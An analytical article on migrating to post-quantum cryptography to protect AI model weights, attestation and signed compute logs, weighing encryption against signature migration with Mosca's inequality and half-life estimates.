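Attestation matters most for model weights. It lets a chip show a remote computer which software it is running. The chip maker puts a private key in each chip and signs the matching public key with its own root key. When a developer loads weights onto rented chips, each chip signs a hash of its software, and the developer's key server checks both signatures before it releases the AES key for the weights.

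A forger who has computed the maker's root key doesn't need a real chip. They can invent a chip key, sign it with the root key, and use that chip key to sign a statement that the approved software is running. If they can reach the key server, for example from inside the cloud company's network, the server sends the AES key to their ordinary computer, and they can then copy the weights.

*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memo, warns that a code-breaking quantum computer could "take control of or impersonate devices, systems, and people". It therefore tells federal agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum methods.

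### Why nobody can undo a completed check

Suppose a server installs a genuine update in 2027 and someone computes the software maker's private key in 2032. That can't change the code the server installed five years earlier. The key is useful to a forger only if some machine still accepts signatures made with it in 2032.

A TLS connection works the same way. The server's signature covers the public shares the two sides made for that session, and nobody checks another signature on the session after it ends. As Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* (2026) explains, an attacker would have to forge the signature in real time.

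Unlike a recorded signature, a recorded ciphertext contains a secret. Whoever breaks the key exchange in 2032 gets the weights file or message that the sender encrypted in 2027.

According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, the NSA calls the signature threat "trust now, exploit later". Unlike with harvest-now-decrypt-later, an adversary has nothing to collect in advance. The danger comes from devices that people install now and that will still trust the old keys when a quantum computer can forge their signatures.

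### The inequality for signatures

A signature used for a live check has to resist forgery only until the check is over, usually a fraction of a second later. Its lifetime x is therefore practically zero, and Mosca's inequality, x + y > z, becomes

y > z

The same condition follows from considering when a forger can act. Forgery becomes possible in year z and stops working in year y, when the last verifier stops accepting the old keys. The forger therefore has y − z years if y is greater than z, and no time otherwise.

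The organisation in the earlier example had nine years of exposed messages, given a four-year migration and a break in year 5. If it also retires its old signing keys within those four years, nobody can forge its signatures, because the break comes a year later.

The migration ends only when verifiers reject the old keys. Cloudflare (2026) warns that adding post-quantum methods is not enough, because an attacker can make a connection fall back to the old ones while both sides still allow them. Some verifiers change very slowly. Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is buying an older root key from GlobalSign so that phones that no longer get software updates will recognise its certificates. Those phones will probably keep accepting the old kind of signature until their owners throw them away.

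#### An AI chip and a web server

Suppose a data centre installs an AI chip today and keeps it for eight years. The chip's boot code, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture, accepts only firmware with an elliptic-curve signature from the maker. If a quantum computer that can forge those signatures is running in five years (z = 5), forgers have 8 − 5 = 3 years to attack the chip. If the data centre installs more chips of the same model two years from now and keeps them until year 10, forgers have five years to attack the fleet.

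A web server inside the same company can change its keys in three months. The company controls every program that connects to the server, so it can make them all reject the old keys at the same time. With y at 0.25 and z at 5, there is no window, and the company could wait more than four years before starting.

The table adds the chance that the break comes before the old keys are gone, using the three scenarios for z.

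| System | y | Window if z = 5 | Early break | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal web server | 3 months | None | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| AI chip installed today | 8 years | 3 years | 86% | 39% | 0% |
| Same model, installed in two years | 10 years | 5 years | 92% | 50% | 0% |

A public website is harder to protect than the internal server. Even if its owner changes the certificate within months, a forger can make a false one with the key of any older certificate authority that browsers still accept. Cloudflare mentions that browsers can defend against this by remembering which sites have used post-quantum certificates and refusing anything older from them, and that public certificate logs can expose false certificates.

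If the unpublished attack that officials hinted at in December is practical, z is already zero for whoever has it, and they can forge signatures now.

### Why later does not mean less urgent

The latest safe time to begin a migration is the year of the break minus the years the migration takes. For the web server, that is four years and nine months from now. For the AI chip, it is 5 − 8 = −3, or three years ago, even though nobody can forge its signatures yet.

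The NSA made the same point about buying equipment in its December statement, warning that failing to require quantum-resistant protection at purchase could "create persistent vulnerabilities and require costly hardware replacement" (quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). In November, the NSA and two partner agencies published questions for buyers to ask suppliers. One of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA, ASD Issue Vendor PQC Readiness Questions*, is whether a device's firmware and boot process can accept post-quantum signatures without the device being replaced.

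Chip attestation seems poorly prepared for quantum computers. Valsorda wrote in April that the keys and roots of Intel's and AMD's protected-computing features are not post-quantum, and that he had heard of no progress on replacing them. He expects to treat such features as barely more than an extra layer of defence. A developer that relies on them to protect its model weights from a cloud company should at least ask the chip maker when post-quantum replacements will be available.

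If a quantum computer needs a month to break each key, an adversary could use that month to decrypt one ordinary recorded TLS session or to recover a chip maker's root key. With the root key, the adversary could forge statements from every chip that depends on it. A slow first machine would therefore be much more useful for forgery than for decrypting a large archive.

An adversary that forges an attestation also gets current weights, which still have their full value. In the middle scenario, weights that it records today keep less than 2 percent of their value, on average, by the time it can decrypt them. It can also use forged attestations to steal later models until someone notices or the old root goes out of use.

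Valsorda says that if systems built on cryptographic identities, such as cryptocurrencies, migrate too late, they will have to choose between letting users be compromised and locking them out. A developer with thousands of old chips would face a similar choice. It could stop accepting the chips' attestations and no longer use the chips for protected work, or keep accepting attestations that might be forged. If the adversary kept its quantum computer secret, the developer wouldn't know it had to choose.

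### The turn towards authentication in 2026

Until this year, most advice put encryption first. Valsorda recommended in an unpublished article changing key exchange immediately and taking more time over signatures, because engineers had designed internet protocols on the assumption that signatures are small. After lower estimates of the size of the quantum computer needed came out in the spring, he decided there was no extra time for signatures if the work had to be finished by 2029 instead of 2035.

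Google had already changed its priorities in March. Its *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* describes decryption as relevant today and forgery as a future threat, but it puts migrating authentication services first and recommends that other engineering teams do the same. Google is also adding post-quantum signatures to Android 17.

Cloudflare followed in April with a 2029 target for its whole product range. In its post, the company accepts that post-quantum certificates add "only effort" if the break is far away. If the break is near, it argues, "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic", because an attacker needs only one overlooked key to get in.

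Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that in December Cloudflare moved its date for post-quantum certificates from around 2029 to 2027. It attributes the move to AI-accelerated security developments and the NSA's recommendation. The change looks smaller when compared with the April roadmap, which already planned these certificates for browser connections by mid-2027 and kept 2029 as the date for completing everything else.

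#### Making the new signatures fit

An ordinary TLS connection carries five signatures and two public keys. Switching them all to ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, would bring the opening exchange to more than ten kilobytes. Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, plan to avoid this with Merkle Tree Certificates.

The issuer hashes every certificate in a large batch, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left at the top. It signs only that hash, and browsers fetch the top hashes in advance. To show that a certificate belongs to the batch, a server sends the neighbouring hash at each level, and the browser uses these to recompute the top hash. For a million certificates, that takes twenty hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The connection then needs one signature and one public key.

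Slides by Stern (2026) list ML-DSA as the general signature method in the NSA's approved suite, but LMS and XMSS for software and firmware. LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions, so a discovery about lattices wouldn't affect them. They are awkward to use because each key can make only a limited number of signatures, and the signer must never reuse a one-time part of the key.

The zero lifetime helps explain why a cautious method suits a chip. If someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA in 2030, the owner of a web server can switch to another method, and the checks the server completed before then remain valid. A chip with fixed boot code can't switch, so its method has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in service.

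Valsorda advises against hybrid signatures, which pair a classical signature with a post-quantum one. He thinks they would add complexity and slow the migration, and that cryptographers now have good reason to trust ML-DSA on its own. He considers hybrid key exchange much easier to add.

### Encryption first or authentication first

The US government still sets an earlier deadline for encryption than for signatures. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June executive order, gives civilian agencies until 31 December 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment (key exchange), and a year longer to move them to post-quantum signatures. Vought's memo extends the programme to the remaining systems, and national security systems follow separate rules.

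| Systems | Key exchange | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Most important civilian systems | End of 2030 | End of 2031 |
| Other civilian systems | 2035 | 2035 |
| New commercial equipment for national security | From 2027 | From 2027 |
| Older national security systems that can't run the new methods | Phase-out by 2030 | Phase-out by 2030 |

The order also calls for a procurement rule that would require certain contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The rule could affect AI companies that sell to the government.

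The order doesn't explain why signatures get an extra year, but its opening paragraph describes the harvesting of US data and doesn't mention forgery. The inequality supports moving key exchange first. An agency that delays its key exchange by a year sends another year of messages that can be recorded, and those with a thirty-year half-life will keep over 80 percent of their value in the middle scenario. Delaying signatures by a year does harm only if the break comes before the agency finishes. In the middle scenario, the chance of a break is about 10 percent by the end of 2030 and 18 percent by the end of 2031.

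The NSA now says that adversaries have already adopted harvesting; the agencies had previously warned only that they might. It has published no evidence. If the claim is right, every month with the old key exchange exposes more data to later decryption, while the old signatures remain safe until a quantum computer can forge them.

Cloudflare also makes an argument against its own priority. The owner of a fast quantum computer might prefer to decrypt recorded traffic because nobody can detect it, while a forgery leaves a false certificate or a strange update for someone to find. Attackers also have easier methods than forging signatures. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026), Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg asks why anyone would use a quantum computer while there are unpatched flaws and "employees who will click a malicious link". She expects attackers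 to use the early machines only on the most valuable keys.

The case for migrating authentication before encryption depends on quantum computers breaking current cryptography soon and on how long the migration takes. Administrators can often change a server's key exchange in its settings. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA considers an upgrade to TLS 1.3 one of the quickest ways to reduce exposure. For signatures, the NSA wants organisations to set up new certificate authorities and roots of trust, reissue their certificates, and re-sign their software and firmware. Many of these steps depend on suppliers. An organisation that starts them only after migrating its encryption may still be working on them when quantum computers can forge its signatures.

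Google and Cloudflare can put authentication first partly because they have already done most of the work of switching to post-quantum encryption. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 percent of browser connections to Cloudflare now use it. But only 18 percent of origin servers, the machines where websites run, support it. An AI developer that still sends weights between data centres with the old key exchange shouldn't follow Google in putting authentication first. This month, it can both switch those transfers to post-quantum key exchange and ask for post-quantum roots in its next chip contract, since the two tasks mostly need different people.

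Switching to post-quantum encryption doesn't protect passwords in traffic that was recorded earlier. An adversary who decrypts an old recording and finds a working password can log in without forging a signature. Cloudflare therefore advises owners to change every password and access token that ever passed through a vulnerable connection once they have made the switch.

### Signed records that people may dispute later

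Some signatures, such as those on contracts, inspection reports and audit logs, have to remain convincing for years. For these, x is how long someone may rely on the record, and the full inequality, x + y > z, applies again.

Suppose a developer has agreed to limit the size of its training runs. In 2027 its chips keep a compute log of how many ran and for how long, and sign each entry with an elliptic-curve key. In 2035 a regulator claims that one of the 2027 runs was too large. The log must remain credible evidence for about eight years, but if z is 5, anyone with a code-breaking quantum computer can forge the chips' signatures from the end of 2031.

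If the developer had access to a quantum computer, it could have written a smaller log in 2034, backdated it to 2027 and signed it with the chips' old keys. If the regulator holds a true copy from 2027 that proves the violation, the developer can also claim that somebody forged it later. In both cases the signature is valid but doesn't show whether the log is genuine, so an honest developer can't use it to prove that its own log is real.

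In the middle scenario, there is about a 45 percent chance that the break will have come by the end of 2035. Even without a public break, either side could argue that one had happened in secret.

The remedy is to timestamp the record before anyone can forge it. In 2027 the developer computes a hash of the log and its signatures, and gives the hash to the regulator and a few independent parties. In 2035 a court hashes the disputed file and compares the result with the 2027 hash. A match shows that this exact file, signatures included, existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged them. The hash doesn't reveal the log as long as the file contains something unpredictable, such as a long random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash.

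The hashes require almost no computing power. If the developer combines all its chips' logs in a Merkle tree every hour and deposits only the top hash, a year's deposits come to about 280 kilobytes. The technique is also well tested. Let's Encrypt has run append-only public logs built on such trees since 2019, so it can add entries but can't change old ones without detection.

A trusted timestamp does a similar job. An independent authority signs the log's hash together with the date. But if the authority uses an elliptic-curve key, a forger with a quantum computer can later make false timestamps. The authority should use a post-quantum signature, such as a hash-based one, or the developer should get a new timestamp covering both the log and the old timestamp before the old signature method can be broken.

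Neither remedy shows that the log was accurate. If the developer disconnected half its chips from the logging system in 2027, the hash preserves a false record. A hash deposited in 2030 also shows only that the file existed by then, so it can't rule out changes made during the previous three years by someone who had the real signing keys. A hash deposited in 2034 is nearly useless, because a forger could have written the whole file just before depositing it.

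## Comparing the assets and deciding what to protect first

Depositing a hash early can protect a signed record, but no similar step can protect a secret that an adversary has already recorded. A defender can still choose which future traffic to protect first, and the half-life model gives a rough way to compare the options.

The table applies the formula to all four kinds of AI secret. It uses the middle scenario for the collapse of public-key encryption, in which there is no break for three years (d = 3) and then a break rate of 0.1 a year (λ = 0.1). The results are an illustration rather than a forecast, because each half-life is a single round number standing for a wide range.

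| Asset | Half-life (h) | Share left in year 3 | λ / (λ + δ) | Expected share left at decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 0.5 years | 1.6% | 0.067 | 0.1% |
| Algorithmic insights | 1 year | 12.5% | 0.126 | 1.6% |
| Government communications | 15 years | 87% | 0.684 | 60% |
| Sensitive personal training data | 20 years | 90% | 0.743 | 67% |

For government communications, three years is a fifth of the half-life, so the share left when a break first becomes possible is 2^(−0.2), or 0.871. The rate of decline δ is 0.693 / 15, or 0.046 a year, which makes the second factor 0.1 / 0.146, or 0.684. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.595, or about 60 percent.

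These half-lives simplify the earlier estimates. The six-month half-life for weights covers only a model's lead over free alternatives. If we also count its dangerous capabilities and its use in attacks on running systems, the whole file keeps about 1.8 percent of its value. The fifteen-year half-life is for a government archive with many candid assessments, and routine correspondence loses value much faster. The twenty-year half-life for personal data is shorter than the thirty years used earlier, which would leave 76 percent of the value.

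### How much the result depends on the inputs

The figure for weights is very sensitive to d and to the half-life. If a break could come after one year instead of three (d = 1), the expected share rises from 0.1 to 1.7 percent, because the value halves only twice, rather than six times, before a break is possible. If d stays at three years but the half-life is three years instead of six months, the share rises to 15 percent. The figure for government communications changes much less. It is 65 percent with d = 1, and 39 percent if the half-life is only seven and a half years.

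The case d = 1 also covers weights that a company sends two years from now, still using the old key exchange. A developer therefore loses little at first by delaying, but more with each new model it sends. A ministry loses about the same amount every year, roughly 60 percent of the value of everything it sends.

The choice of d and λ changes the distance between the rows but not their order, because a secret with a shorter half-life always keeps a smaller share. In the early scenario, where a break could come at any time, weights keep 15 percent, insights 27 percent, government communications 84 percent and personal data 88 percent. That scenario is hard to dismiss while the NSA's December warning remains unexplained. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* cites a US official who said the warning concerns a different discovery from the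 one in Anthropic's lattice papers.

### From shares to losses

The expected loss is the share multiplied by the secret's starting value. The weights would need to start out about 570 times as valuable as the government archive (0.595 divided by 0.00105) for the expected losses to be equal. If a state would pay $1 billion for a frontier model's weights on the day of the transfer, a recording of that transfer has an expected value of about $1 million, the same as a recording of an archive worth $1.8 million on the day it is sent.

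The factor of 570 is only a rough estimate. It drops to about 34 if we use the 1.8 percent figure for the whole weights file. In the early scenario, where the whole file keeps 20 percent of its value, it drops to about four, and a frontier model could easily be worth four times as much to a foreign state as one ministry's correspondence about AI. The case for worrying less about recorded weights depends on having at least a few years before anyone can decrypt them.

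The formula also measures only what the adversary gains. A foreign state might pay very little for a million people's conversations about their illnesses, but those people could still be badly hurt if the conversations became public. A developer that ranked its secrets by market price would put its users' data too low.

Few organisations hold all four kinds of asset in the table. A ministry has no frontier weights to protect, and a developer usually holds only its own side of its correspondence with governments. In practice, most developers are comparing personal data, which keeps about two thirds of its value, with weights and insights, which keep very little.

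### How far the migration has got

The defender has more control over y, the migration time, than over the other two terms in Mosca's inequality. For encryption, the migration ends when every connection that carries the secret uses a post-quantum key exchange.

Browsers have adopted post-quantum encryption quickly. Cloudflare's *Conventional cryptography is under threat* (2025) reports that over 35 percent of human web traffic to its network was protected in March 2025, and Tom's Hardware gives 73 percent for December 2026. But only 18 percent of origin servers, which Cloudflare reaches over a second connection, support post-quantum encryption.

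Cloudflare measures browser support by share of requests and origin support by share of servers, so a busy origin server counts the same as an idle one. The 82 percent of origin servers without support may carry much more or much less than 82 percent of the traffic.

*Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, gives one reason for the slow progress on the second connection. In TLS 1.3, the connecting side has to guess which key exchange the server supports and send a public share for it in the first message. Cloudflare always guessed an ordinary elliptic curve, whose share takes 32 bytes. The hybrid's share takes 1,216 bytes, which makes the message too long for a single network packet, and about 0.34 percent of servers in an earlier study failed when they received such a message. Cloudflare therefore only advertised that it could use the hybrid and left it to the server to request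 a second attempt, but some servers that supported the hybrid never sent that request.

Cloudflare now tests every origin server daily, offering one method at a time, and then starts connections with the strongest method that works. In the first group of well over a million domains, about 33 percent prefer the hybrid and 64 percent have stayed with the old curve. The tests also found thousands of servers that support the hybrid, though their traffic had never shown it. Support had grown from 0.5 percent of servers in 2023 to 12.8 percent in September, when Cloudflare announced the change. The 18 percent in December would be a sharp rise if the counts are comparable.

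An AI developer could have the same problem on its own network. Two machines may both run software that supports the hybrid and still agree on the old method because of a years-old setting, so the developer has to check which method each pair actually uses. For transfers of weights, it can also forbid the old methods entirely. Ahmad and colleagues advise most website owners against this, because a server without the hybrid then can't connect. But a failed copy between two data centres is much better than an exposed one, and it is easy to notice and repeat.

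#### What cloud companies and AI laboratories disclose

Blanco-Romero and colleagues list what the largest cloud companies had announced by March 2026. Amazon offers hybrid key exchange on two kinds of load balancer, the machines that spread incoming connections over many servers. Google has added post-quantum cryptography to its internal services and Chrome, and Microsoft aims to finish its full transition by 2033. Amazon also announced in 2025 that its key-management service accepts hybrid key exchange. The AES key that decrypts stored weights travels over the connection to that service, which uses the hybrid only if the customer's software requests it.

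Products for links between sites arrived later. Cloudflare (2026) made hybrid key exchange generally available for its IPsec service in April, and confirmed that it works with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet. Cloudflare had protected many of its own internal connections as early as 2023, according to Help Net Security.

AI laboratories disclose much less. For years, OpenAI has told business customers that it encrypts stored data with AES-256 and data in transit with TLS 1.2 or later. AES-256 is a good choice, but TLS 1.2 has no standard post-quantum key exchange, so OpenAI could keep this promise and still use connections that a quantum computer could decrypt. None of the leading laboratories appears to have published which key exchange protects its weights transfers, storage traffic or links to data suppliers. Some of these connections may be safe anyway. For example, a laboratory that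 rents computers from Google might benefit from Google's internal work without mentioning it.

Outsiders can test a laboratory's public API, for example with a tool from Cloudflare, but they can't test the laboratory's internal links. If the API sits behind Cloudflare, the tool tests only the connection to Cloudflare.

### What each measure can do

Hybrid key exchange helps with all four assets because it protects whatever the connection carries. It adds a little over a kilobyte in each direction, which is negligible for a two-terabyte file. Its main risk is a quantum attack on ML-KEM, which the elliptic-curve half couldn't stop. In April 2024, Yilei Chen claimed a quantum algorithm for lattice problems close to those behind ML-KEM, and according to Cloudflare, experts took ten days to find the error that invalidated it.

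Senders can allow for some progress in such attacks by using larger keys. The web's usual hybrid contains ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes. Stern's slides list only the largest, ML-KEM-1024, for key exchange in US national security systems. The larger size adds a few hundred bytes to each opening message, which seems acceptable for a secret that has to last thirty years. Larger keys wouldn't help if someone broke the method completely. Blanco-Romero and colleagues suggest frequent fresh key exchanges as a further precaution against a flaw in the new methods.

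Some old programs can't use the hybrid. Cloudflare suggests sending their traffic through a tunnel, an outer encrypted connection that does use it, so that nobody has to upgrade each program first. The tunnel protects the traffic only while it is inside. A tunnel also makes the old program easy to forget, and old cryptography can stay in use for a long time. Cryptographers considered the hash function MD5 insecure by 2004, but RADIUS, a protocol for logging in to company networks, still relied on it twenty years later.

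Symmetric keys delivered in advance would protect traffic even if lattice-based cryptography were broken. They suit a few fixed links, such as those between a developer's data centres or between a ministry and a testing institute. Connecting ten sites to each other takes 45 keys, one for each pair, but a thousand laptops would need 499,500. Anyone who steals a key can read all the recorded traffic encrypted with it, so the owners should replace it often and never send the replacement over a vulnerable connection. IPsec and TLS 1.3 both let engineers combine a delivered key with a fresh key exchange, so that an adversary has to both steal the key and break the exchange.

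Sending a secret less often reduces the chance that someone captures it. If each transfer of a weights file has an independent 5 percent chance of complete capture, ten transfers give an adversary a 40 percent chance of getting the file at least once, and two transfers give about 10 percent. The benefit disappears if the adversary has a permanent tap on the line, since one transfer is then enough. Developers can also leave out the most sensitive parts, such as names in training data or transcripts of weapons-related tests.

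Shorter retention works in a similar way, because a developer can't resend a conversation it has deleted. A developer that keeps conversations for five years and copies its full archive to a second site every month sends each conversation about sixty times. If it deletes them after thirty days, it sends each one once or twice.

Changing passwords, access tokens and other credentials can make an existing recording less valuable. A password recorded in 2024 is worthless in 2034 if its owner changed it in 2027. The owner should switch the connection to post-quantum encryption before changing the password, because otherwise an attacker could record the new one and decrypt it later too. Retraining a model inside a weapon, or repairing a flaw described in a recorded report, can also reduce a recording's value. This approach doesn't work for a medical history or the name of an informant, because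 neither can be replaced.

#### Why re-encrypting a file doesn't protect an old copy

Suppose a company encrypts a backup with an AES key and wraps that key with an RSA public key. In 2026 an adversary copies the encrypted backup and the wrapped key. In 2027 the company re-encrypts its backup with a new AES key and wraps that key using a quantum-resistant method. The adversary still has the 2026 copy, and if it later recovers the RSA private key with a quantum computer, it can unwrap the old AES key and decrypt that copy.

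Re-encryption does protect the backup from anyone who copies it after 2027, as long as the company also destroys its older backups. It can also help if the adversary copied the file but not the wrapped key. In that case, the company can make the stolen file useless by destroying every copy of the old key, wrapped or not, before the adversary gets one. But a company seldom knows what the adversary took, so it should assume that the adversary has both the file and the wrapped key.

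### Should laboratories spend on intruders first?

Many security engineers would object that an AI lab has more pressing problems than quantum computers, because thieves can already break in or recruit an employee.

The half-life model shows which secrets this objection fits best. A thief who starts today and succeeds at a constant yearly rate r gets an expected share of r / (r + δ), since there is no safe period. This equals the share from waiting to decrypt a recording when r is only 0.15 percent a year for weights, about 1.1 percent for insights, and about 7 percent for government communications and personal data.

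A laboratory should therefore spend most of its budget for protecting weights on defending against intruders and insiders. The case for putting theft first is weaker for personal data, because a thief needs a fairly high chance of success to do as well as an attacker who records encrypted traffic now and decrypts it later. That attacker can also record many organisations at once.

The two kinds of protection mostly don't compete for the same money, though the objection also assumes they do. Sending fewer copies, deleting data early and changing credentials all help against ordinary thieves too. So do encrypting model weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (a guarded device that releases them only when needed), which the NSA recommended in 2024, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024).

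A new key exchange gives very little protection against an intruder, but it is cheap. Cloudflare includes its post-quantum upgrades in every plan at no extra cost, and recent versions of the main encryption libraries already contain the hybrid key exchange. Suppose a laboratory spends $200,000 of staff time finding and changing its internal links, and a recording of its weights has an expected value of $1 million to an adversary. The work pays for itself on one transfer if the chance of complete capture is above about one in five. With the 1.8 percent estimate for the whole file, a chance of about one in ninety is enough. These amounts are invented, and they treat the adversary's gain as the laboratory's loss, but they illustrate that a small risk can justify the change.

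Changing only the key exchange, which Cloudflare describes as "one big push", is a much smaller job than a complete migration and far less expensive. The US government has estimated that a complete migration of its own systems would cost about $7.1 billion, not counting national security systems. A laboratory with a small security team would be making a mistake if it paused its work against intruders to list every old certificate in the company.

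### An order of protection

Most organisations can't change every connection at once because they have to wait for suppliers or for a few busy engineers, so they need an order. This one starts with the traffic for which each month of delay does the most harm.

1. Connections that carry long-lived secrets about people, and working methods for weapons. For governments, this means candid assessments and anything that could identify a source. For developers, it means users' conversations and health records, including on the connection between a content-delivery company and the developer's own servers. If a supplier needs a year to upgrade, the sender should use a post-quantum tunnel or deliver the most sensitive files by hand.
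2. Long-lived public keys that protect archives, such as an RSA key that wraps backups or receives encrypted email. Each new file under such a key adds to what a single quantum calculation would open. For backups, the owner can wrap the file keys with AES-256 instead.
3. Records of security design, and the weights of models in equipment with a long service life. Both can stay useful to an attacker for years after the newest commercial model has become ordinary.
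4. Transfers of frontier weights, and the key-management connections that release the keys to them. They rank low because their value fades so fast, but there are few of them and the developer often controls both ends. It should change them now if that doesn't delay the work above.
5. Staff traffic that contains algorithmic insights. Up-to-date browsers and chat services may already protect much of it, and colleagues who change jobs will carry many of the insights out anyway.

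After each switch, the owner should change the credentials that crossed the old connection, starting with those that give access to weights or to large stores of personal data.

If a practical attack on 256-bit curves were confirmed, frontier weights would move to the top of the list. A state with such an attack could decrypt a transfer on the day it was recorded, before the model lost any value.
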